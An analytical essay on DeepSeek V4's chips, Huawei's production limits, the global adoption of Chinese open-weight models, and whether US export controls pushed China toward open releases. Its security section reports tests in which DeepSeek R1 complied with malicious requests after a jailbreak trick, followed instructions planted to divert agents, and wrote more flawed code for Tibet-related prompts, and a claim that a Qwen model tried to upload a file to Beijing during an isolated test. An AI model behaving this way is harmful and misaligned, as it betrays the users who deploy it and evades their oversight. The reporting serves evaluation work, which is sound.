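DeepSeek released previews of two open-weight V4 models on April 24, 2026. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion of them per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and activates 13 billion. DeepSeek tested one important piece of V4's software on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, but at first published only the Nvidia version.

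Hours after the release, Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters. Nobody outside the companies knew how the work was split between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, according to Quartz (2026).

The published weights suggest that DeepSeek trained its V4 models on Nvidia chips. Developers begin training by filling a model with random numbers, which depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of them. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November, used these traces to match V4-Flash to Nvidia's B200 or B300 and V4-Pro to the GB200 or GB300. All four belong to the Blackwell generation, which requires a US licence for export to China. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models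 whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that V4-Flash's training started on Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that it continued on them. DeepSeek could have created the initial weights on Blackwell chips and trained them on others, though it had little reason to. Huawei's statement may also be true, since its chips could have done a later part of the training. The analysis doesn't show where the Blackwell chips were located, and until November 2026 DeepSeek could generally have rented them legally outside China.

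DeepSeek had already tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, citing industry sources, reported that DeepSeek now plans to try again with V5 (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). It reportedly aims to train V5 on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

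Meituan, another Chinese company, may have trained a model without Nvidia chips before DeepSeek. It said it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights.

### Which chips serve it

V4 could run on Huawei's chips from the day it came out. It could also run on chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, whose support for a new model had typically lagged Nvidia's by months, according to TrendForce. But chips were in short supply, and DeepSeek warned that it would have trouble serving V4 to many users at once until Huawei's Ascend 950 arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported. DeepSeek also expected to cut V4-Pro's price as Huawei made more of the chips. V4-Pro already cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $30 from OpenAI and $25 from Anthropic, according to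 Fortune (2026).

On December 1, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, a later model, and published the software it uses to run them. Over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)).

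Those are good speeds, but the chips did less work than the length of the requests suggests. DeepSeek found 97.2% of the input tokens in its cache, a store of earlier computations, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 tokens from scratch in an average request. Such heavy use of the cache is normal for AI agents, which resend the same long history at every step, but a service with less repeated input would need more chips.

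"Substantial" could mean a small or a large share of DeepSeek's traffic. The same software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can still use either company's chips. Even so, this is a clear advance since an earlier report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, when Western hardware still processed most of DeepSeek's tokens.

### Why training is harder to move

Inference divides into many small, separate jobs. A compressed version of V4-Flash fits on one server with eight Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a guide for vLLM, a popular program for running models. If that server fails, others can take over its users. In training, chips constantly exchange results, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up thousands of others. The chips also have to work backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight, which takes additional software and much more memory.

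Most of the software for both jobs was written for Nvidia's CUDA programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. To avoid rewriting everything by hand, DeepSeek wrote much of V4's low-level code in TileLang, a language that can target different chips. On September 30 it released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its own code libraries (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*).

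Huawei's new systems appear to have enough network bandwidth to run V4. The model consists of many sub-networks called experts, spread across chips, and each token must travel to the few that will process it. DeepSeek hides the travel time by computing on some tokens while others are in transit. By its formula, V4-Pro needs 1 gigabyte a second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. An Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second, so it needs roughly 160 gigabytes a second. Huawei's new systems offer each chip 1,000 gigabytes a second, although chips far apart have to share parts of the network.

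*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measures the difficulty of training on Huawei chips. The team gave V4-Pro further training on the older Ascend 910C. With existing open-source software, the chips ran at 11.67% of their theoretical speed. Communication between chips took up 52.2% of the running time, mostly to combine partial results and pass work from one stage to the next. V4's method of picking out the relevant parts of a long text was another bottleneck, because the chips spent most of that step fetching scattered data instead of calculating. Extensive tuning raised the chips' speed to 34.22% of the theoretical maximum.

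That tuning makes a big difference to the number of chips a developer needs. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's active parameters by its training tokens and by six. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

About 5,000 Ascend 910Cs could do this in three months at the tuned speed, or about 14,000 at the original speed. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026, so China has enough for a run of this size. Keeping thousands of them working together for months is harder, and the Shenzhen team's further training of a finished model was a lesser test of that. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) likewise found that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training.

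### How much Huawei can make

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its Ascend 950 can do 2 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, against 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

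Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when memory speed matters most, such as when a model generates an answer token by token. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how few of its chips will use Chinese HBM:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
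|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed the 950PR around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip handles the first stage of inference, reading the user's request, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory speed. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. DeepSeek has eased the shortage by reducing how much memory its model needs. V4-Pro uses only a tenth as much as V3.2 to keep track of a million-token text, though Nvidia's customers can use the same method.

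Fabrication is the other limit. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors in the same area as the TSMC process Nvidia is moving to. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei made the 950's processors smaller, probably so that fewer would contain defects, so the newer chip does only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as the 910C on Epoch AI's measure. Quality still varies, and Shan and Patel found that Huawei sells the 950 in many versions, pairing weaker processors with weaker memory.

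### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect of these limits. It has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI.

Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units on each building in satellite images, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. It excluded buildings with too little cooling for AI chips, and judged which of the others were running partly from moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers. To work out which chips filled each building, it used its own estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed a four-month gap between sale and installation.

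Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3–12% of Colossus 2. Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, and the estimate would be wrong if Huawei left racks empty or sent its chips elsewhere.

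Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it isn't representative of the country because other Chinese sites use Nvidia's chips. It is growing slowly, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have computing power equivalent to 141,000 H100s in early 2028. It is also not a purely Chinese substitute for American technology. A teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

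### Whether the controls sped up substitution

eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), on a website of DeepSeek's home city, credits US controls with accelerating China's effort to build its own chips, software and models. There is a good argument for this. Controls on Nvidia's sales give Chinese developers a reason to fix Huawei's software, and their fixes make its chips more useful to the next developer. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

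But US controls also limit Huawei's supply of chipmaking machines and HBM. By September 2026, Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because Chinese demand far exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. When Huawei can already sell everything it makes, more customers do little to raise its output. The controls on Nvidia's sales have probably sped up software work more than chip production.

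Supporters of the controls can accept that they speed up Huawei's progress and still want to keep them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Somewhat faster progress at Huawei may be acceptable if the aim is to limit China's total compute over those years, but it matters more if the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips for decades.

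Beijing has limited imports of the H200 and wants companies to use Chinese chips for inference, which makes the effect of the US controls hard to isolate. Cheap electricity in several provinces also makes Huawei's less efficient chips more affordable to run. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, four years before Washington restricted AI chips, so some of this effort would have happened without the controls.

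Comparing training with inference partly tests whether American controls alone were enough to make developers switch to Huawei's chips. Beijing was willing to let in some Nvidia chips for training, so American rules were the main barrier there. Yet DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers appear to have moved to newer Nvidia chips for training in 2026. DeepSeek adopted Huawei's chips for inference, where Beijing was pushing for them. This suggests that American controls alone were not enough. But inference is also technically easier to move to Huawei's chips, so the same pattern could have appeared without pressure from Beijing.

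James judged in August that Chinese chips had cornered their home market, but sales figures don't settle the matter because both governments were keeping many of Nvidia's chips out. Research spending and patents at the world's large chipmakers wouldn't settle it either, because most of these companies are sellers. If they kept innovating after 2022, that would show they could absorb the loss of Chinese customers, but it would show little about how quickly those customers switched to Huawei, or why.

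Sales abroad would better show whether Huawei's chips can compete without a protected market than sales in China. Huawei has shelved its global chip sales, but around the start of December it began offering computing on the Ascend 950 to overseas cloud customers, TechNode reported. Many of these customers can also rent Nvidia's chips and aren't subject to Beijing's purchasing rules, although American warnings about the legal risks of using Ascend may deter some from choosing Huawei.

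## How widely Chinese open-weight models are used

Chinese AI models have spread abroad far more easily than Chinese chips. Huawei can't make enough processors for customers at home, while anyone can copy Alibaba's Qwen models at almost no cost to the company. Alibaba has published the weights of more than 460 Qwen models since 2023, and they are now the most downloaded model family in the world. How much people use them is harder to establish, because researchers can count downloads, modified copies, tokens and scientific papers, but not what people do with a model on their own machines.

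### What download counts measure

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion (56%), American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. The Chinese total passed the American total in late July 2025. Qwen alone had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama. The paper also gives a total of over 3 billion for all the tracked models, which may be the count before Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the older data.

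These figures count every request to Hugging Face for a model file as a download. A bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one download to the total, fewer than a software test that fetches the model every night. The figures exclude downloads from other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Lambert and Brand found the same trends in other usage data, but warned that automated downloads inflate the totals, especially for small models.

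The regional figures are also based on where a model's developer is headquartered, not where its users live, so they do not show how much of the demand for Chinese models comes from outside China.

Small models account for most downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models together had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined. Hugging Face's August 2026 report covered every kind of model on the platform. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters made up 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion made up 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

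The tiny model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family. Lambert and Brand left such models out because they don't generate text. This may be one reason they found a higher Chinese share than the 41% that Hugging Face found in the spring, a figure 龙 cites in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

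DeepSeek led among the largest models, with 47% of downloads of those with more than 250 billion parameters, while Qwen led among models with fewer than 10 billion. A download of DeepSeek's R1 probably represents more computing than a download of a small Qwen model, because few people download hundreds of gigabytes just to test their software.

### Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads

On August 14, 2026, Hugging Face reported that Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The Qwen figure is close to Lambert and Brand's total for all developers only by coincidence. Alibaba then announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) described this as the total for the previous six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's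 most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article on a Chinese trade-promotion website, described it as the total to date on all platforms.

| Qwen downloads | Period | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | To January 2026 | Hugging Face, according to the Qwen team |
| 942 million | November 2023 to March 2026 | Text-generating models on Hugging Face, according to Lambert and Brand |
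| 2.045 billion | 2026, to about the end of July | Hugging Face's own count |
| More than 3 billion | Six months or all time, depending on the account | All platforms, according to Alibaba |

The 3 billion figure fits the other figures better if it counts all-time downloads. Adding the 700 million downloads reported in the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) to the 2.045 billion from 2026 gives about 2.75 billion on Hugging Face alone, which leaves about 250 million for ModelScope and other platforms. If the 3 billion covered only six months, those platforms would have to account for well over a billion.

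TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* treated the difference between Alibaba's download figure and Hugging Face's as an exaggeration. Alibaba's figure is plausible if it covers all platforms and all years, though outsiders can't check the part from its own platform. Qwen leads by a wide margin on either figure.

### Derivative models

Adapting an open model and publishing the result, called a derivative, takes more commitment than downloading the model, so derivatives are better evidence of what developers choose to build on. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that had only been repackaged to run on a personal computer.

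Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models, and that developers were adding 180–210 a day. By December there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000, but that figure may again include other platforms.

Most of these models probably have very few users. Across Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads. Even a useful derivative may be little more than a compressed copy of the original.

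The lead in derivatives has also changed quickly. The French company Mistral's models were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's share reached 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11% by February 2026. Developers can switch to a better base model for their next project, so Qwen's position may be no more secure than Mistral's or Meta's was.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use many companies' models through one account. Because it records the tokens each model processes, its data measure use more directly than download counts do. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, reaching 72.7% in January 2026.

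The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month. They leave out closed models such as GPT and Claude, people who use ChatGPT directly, companies that buy from a developer or a large cloud provider, and anyone running a model on their own hardware.

Qwen leads in downloads but handles few of the tokens on OpenRouter. In January, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, which left at most 14.4% for Qwen and all other Chinese models together. Token shares can also rise or collapse within months. Xiaomi started from zero with a model it released only in December, while Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

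龙 reported that by July 2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter, open or closed, all came from Chinese developers, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked seventh. But OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch models often. On Vercel, a platform for building websites and apps, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June. If Chinese models handled 70% of those open-model requests, they would account for about 23% of all AI requests on Vercel.

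Chinese models' share of spending would be even lower. If customers bought 70% of their output tokens from DeepSeek and 30% from OpenAI, at the April 2026 prices of $3.48 and $30 per million tokens respectively, DeepSeek would receive 21% of the money.

Many companies now divide their work roughly this way, sending simple tasks to cheap models and difficult ones to expensive models. The cheap models are close behind. Leading open models take two to five months to match closed ones, according to Hugging Face's autumn report as cited by 凤凰网, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the delay at 4.4 months. Customers may also worry about losing access to a closed model. Overseas users of Anthropic's Fable 5 briefly lost access in the summer of 2026, under a ban that Rai counts among the export controls on AI.

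### Use in scientific research

Scientific papers are better evidence of who uses Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Software classifiers then separated papers whose authors had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one, and removed disclosures that authors had used a chatbot to help with writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier that detected use was 89% accurate, but Dunivin measured that mainly against labels from another AI model, which had agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 150 passages.

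About 40% of the papers used only one family of models. Dunivin focused on these because choosing a single model reveals a preference, whereas a researcher comparing ten models may include Qwen just for completeness. In 2026 Qwen appeared in 22.0% of single-family papers, Llama in 8.6% and DeepSeek in 3.0%. OpenAI's GPT models still led with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023. In papers that used several families, Qwen (62.1%) had nearly caught up with GPT (64.6%).

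Dunivin then looked at 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author's institution was available. A statistical model adjusted for the date and research field, since Chinese researchers might simply work more in fields that favour open models. These are the estimated chances that a paper used a Chinese open-weight model:

| First or last author | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
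| At a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Chinese name, no known Chinese institution | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| No observed link to China | 0.3% | 9.2% |

The rise from 0.3% to 9.2% is good evidence that Chinese models have spread among researchers outside China, though they are still four times as common in papers from Chinese institutions. Part of the difference may be due to access, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. But if access explained all of it, researchers in China should also use more Western open models, and they use slightly fewer (15.0%, against 18.5% for authors with no observed link to China). They also still use closed models, which account for the remaining 48% of their papers.

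The exact percentages are less certain because many recent papers lack data on the authors' institutions. Dunivin could identify a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Open models made up 35.8% of the 2026 papers in the analysis but 44.0% of all single-family papers that year, so the overall estimates for Chinese models are probably too low. The estimated gap between the groups could be too large or too small. Papers also appear months after the research. More than half of the single-family papers are in computer science, so they provide little evidence about use in hospitals or factories.

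### What adoption brings Alibaba

Alibaba may release weights for several reasons, possibly including American chip controls, but not for direct income. Hugging Face examined 178 Chinese models from 2026 with more than 20 billion parameters. According to CCPIT, 81% had Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which let a company build a product on the model and sell it without paying the developer. None of the 178 prohibited commercial use.

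Developers of open-weight models have to make money from related services. Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud to business customers in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa, and a company that already knows the model may prefer to rent it from Alibaba. But another cloud provider can download the same weights and compete on price, and the customer may run them on Nvidia's chips. Alibaba has said that it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, TNW reported.

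Alibaba also doesn't automatically learn from its users. A company that runs Qwen privately sends nothing back to Alibaba, which benefits from other people's improvements only when they publish them. The feedback in Luong's digital loop would therefore have to come from published improvements.

Qwen's popularity gives Alibaba some influence over other companies' software. People download about 40 million copies of Qwen each month in GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines, nearly twice as many as for Google's Gemma and more than five times as many as for Llama, according to 华尔街见闻. Makers of chips and software for running models therefore have a strong reason to support Qwen early. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, many of them adapted to their own chips.

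This influence is limited because others control much of the infrastructure. Hugging Face is an American platform, and most of the software agents that visit it are American. Anthropic's Claude Code made up 44.4% of agent traffic in July and OpenAI's Codex 20.8%, so many developers evidently use closed American models to work with open ones. Widespread use of its models also doesn't give Alibaba a vote in the bodies that write formal technical standards. If Ding is right, most of Qwen's economic benefit will go to the countries that use it.

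Beijing could also interrupt Qwen's spread. It has considered restricting overseas access to China's best models, according to TNW. If it did, developers abroad would stop receiving new versions and would probably switch to another model family within a year or two, as they did when Llama fell behind.

### Security and censorship

A company that runs Qwen on its own servers does not have to send Alibaba any data, so fears about Chinese companies reading customers' data apply mainly to Chinese apps and cloud services. Chinese models' behaviour is a separate concern, and the best-known tests of it involved DeepSeek's 2025 models.

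The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

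The Commerce Department also promotes American AI exports, so it stands to benefit from such results, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason. A company that uses such a model as an agent would need its own protection against planted instructions. The result on malicious requests matters less for choosing between open models, because anyone with the weights can also train the safeguards out of an American model.

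Censorship may also affect work unrelated to politics. The American security company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs and found serious security flaws in 19% of them. The figure rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told R1 that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate sabotage. Users would have trouble noticing the problem because the code would look normal.

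Users can remove some of the censorship by retraining a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about topics censored in China. Few users have the staff to do this, and retraining on known topics doesn't guarantee that the model will behave well on others. These tests are a reason to test Qwen before relying on it, but they didn't cover its 2026 models and so don't show that those models have the same faults.

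### American open models

In August 2025, a month after the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed open models, OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models. By March 2026 they had been downloaded 79 million times, compared with 118 million downloads of DeepSeek's models since July 2025. The larger version, GPT-OSS 120B, did especially well for its size. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of the tenth-most-downloaded model of similar size at the same age. After 180 days, GPT-OSS 120B had 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark, while DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below the benchmark for its size.

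Other American developers started much further behind. Nvidia, IBM and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI together had about 54 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen gained more than 600 million from September to March.

American companies also released few very large open models. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. In the other two months, the largest original American releases were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion. Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters in that period were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many came from chip companies, which benefit when people run open models on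 their chips, whichever country the models come from.

The US government debated a ban affecting open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. On August 10, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning the next day. Both models have about 30 billion parameters and suit agents running on local machines.

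They compete directly with Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released the same month. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise in the platform's history. But likes are a poor guide to lasting use. In Hugging Face's August report, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded of 2026.

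## Did chip controls push Chinese developers towards open models?

Chinese companies have taken the lead in open-weight models while working under American chip controls, and some researchers think the controls are partly responsible. A company with too few chips to serve many users can publish its weights and let customers run the model on their own hardware. Developers who can run only a few experiments gain more from seeing one another's results. Companies that have lost access to foreign chips may also want software that no foreign government can take away.

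The most direct test of this idea is *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). It found that Chinese developers copied much more open AI software around major US policy announcements, while American developers copied only slightly more. But the study's method can't show that the announcements caused the rise, and it measured what developers copied rather than why companies released their models.

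### Forks around US policy announcements

GitHub is an American website where developers share code in projects called repositories. Forking a repository means copying it into one's own account, usually to change it without affecting the original. Jin and colleagues counted forks of repositories related to large language models around four US policy events, using the week before each as the baseline.

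On average, weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the one they associate with the United States:

0.143 − 0.012 = 0.131

The Chinese series gained about one extra fork a week for every seven repositories, compared with one for every 83 in the American series. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly restricted advanced chips, as one would expect if the controls had an effect.

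Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. The 0.131 is the effect of US policy on Chinese developers only if forks in both series would have risen by the same amount without the policy, and if the policy did not affect American developers. The data give several reasons to doubt that both conditions hold.

Jin and colleagues did not know where each developer lived, so they inferred the country from the time of day each fork was made. They assigned forks made at hour 17 or earlier to China and later ones to the United States, which gives China 18 hours of the day and the United States six. In UTC, which GitHub's records use, the Chinese period also covers the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York.

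The longer period could produce much of the gap by itself. If forks had risen evenly around the clock, with no difference between countries, the total rise of 0.155 would split into 0.116 for the Chinese series and 0.039 for the American one. That difference of about 0.08 is 60% of the gap Jin and colleagues measured, and European or Indian developers could account for some of the rest.

The calculation also uses absolute numbers, so if the Chinese series started at ten times the American level, equal percentage growth would make its rise ten times as large. The supplement repeats the analysis on a logarithmic scale, which normally helps with this problem. But the method adds one to each count before taking the logarithm, and for repositories with only zero or one fork a week, the result is the original count in different units.

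The choice of events matters too:

| US policy event | What it did | What else could have affected forks |
|---|---|---|
| August 9, 2022 | The CHIPS and Science Act subsidised American chipmaking | It was not an export control |
| October 7, 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | China's National Day holiday ran from October 1 to 7 |
| October 17, 2023 | Tighter controls on AI chips | Zhipu released its open ChatGLM3 model ten days later |
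| December 2, 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Thanksgiving fell four days earlier, and DeepSeek released its open V3 model on December 26 |

Chinese developers would probably have forked more repositories after the October 2022 holiday even without US chip controls. Thanksgiving has the opposite effect on the comparison, because it lowers the American baseline and makes the later American rise look larger. Both 2022 events came before ChatGPT's release, when far fewer developers worked with language models.

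Jin and colleagues also tracked forks of other software, which would show a holiday effect, but they did not subtract any change in those forks from the 0.131. If those forks had risen by, say, 0.08 more in the Chinese series than in the American one, only the remaining 0.051 would be specific to language models.

Even an accurate count of GitHub forks would be weak evidence of use. Forking takes one click, many developers never change their copy, and most people get model weights from Hugging Face or ModelScope rather than GitHub. The count for China would also include a developer in Shanghai who forked Meta's Llama code. Such forks may show demand for open models in China, but they don't explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek chose to release theirs openly.

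The supplement fairly describes the results as "descriptive and quasi-experimental evidence about timing and relative response". The title, *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*, makes a stronger, causal claim.

### Efficiency research and American patents

Chip controls could also have changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for ways to use less compute, such as compressing models, fine-tuning only a few of their parameters and running them on phones. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese one for each quarter, then compared the difference with that of the third quarter of 2022, just before the first broad chip controls. The Chinese count rose relative to the American one in several of these areas.

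The gap in counts could have grown even if Chinese researchers did not shift towards efficiency. Suppose each country started with 100 efficiency papers out of 1,000 papers on AI. If China's total output tripled and America's doubled, with efficiency still a tenth of each, the gap would grow from zero to 100 papers. Jin and colleagues also counted each author separately, so a paper by ten people in China added ten to the Chinese count. The main results use counts, but the supplement also plots efficiency's share of research, which is a better measure of emphasis.

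A shift towards efficiency is still plausible, given how much DeepSeek has worked to reduce the memory and computation its models use. But it would not explain why developers release open models, since a company with a closed model benefits just as much from lower costs.

Jin and colleagues also studied preprints that named a model in the title or abstract, from 35 American and 11 Chinese groups of companies. Companies from both countries worked with both countries' models, though they modestly preferred their own. But in US patents and patent applications, they found frequent mentions of Llama, ChatGPT and Claude and hardly any of Qwen or DeepSeek.

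Jin and colleagues think legal and political caution keeps Chinese models out of patents, so patents understate their role in American business. That may be right, but delay could also explain much of the difference. US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so most of those filed after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 could not have appeared before mid-2026. ChatGPT had come out about two years before R1. A company can also test Qwen in a research paper without using it in a product.

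### Other reasons to publish weights

Companies can favour open models without being short of chips. Meta published Llama's weights while buying huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and France's Mistral published model weights without facing American controls like those on China. The Chinese government had also supported open source before 2022. Jin and colleagues trace this support to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, and China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 promoted open-source communities.

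Chinese developers had another reason to release open models, which was that they entered the market late. A company with few customers loses little by giving its model away and may gain a reputation. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about the chip restrictions but explained open releases mainly as a way to earn respect and attract talent. DeepSeek's success then put pressure on its competitors. Baidu's chief executive was still arguing for closed models in 2024, well after the chip controls began. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open its next major model. That timing fits competition with DeepSeek better than a response to the controls.

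Open weights also help Chinese companies reach foreign customers who don't trust their cloud services. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) describes these cheaper models as a challenge to the American bet on frontier models. But running a model locally does not remove every reason for distrust. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes for the same business customers, so it has an interest in publicising such results. A company running Qwen on its own servers can at least block the connection.

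Alibaba can also earn money from its open models through its cloud business, but developers without one may need other sources of revenue. Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese laboratories could ask cloud platforms to pay for hosting their open-weight models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Users could still download the weights, but other companies could no longer sell access to the models without paying the laboratories.

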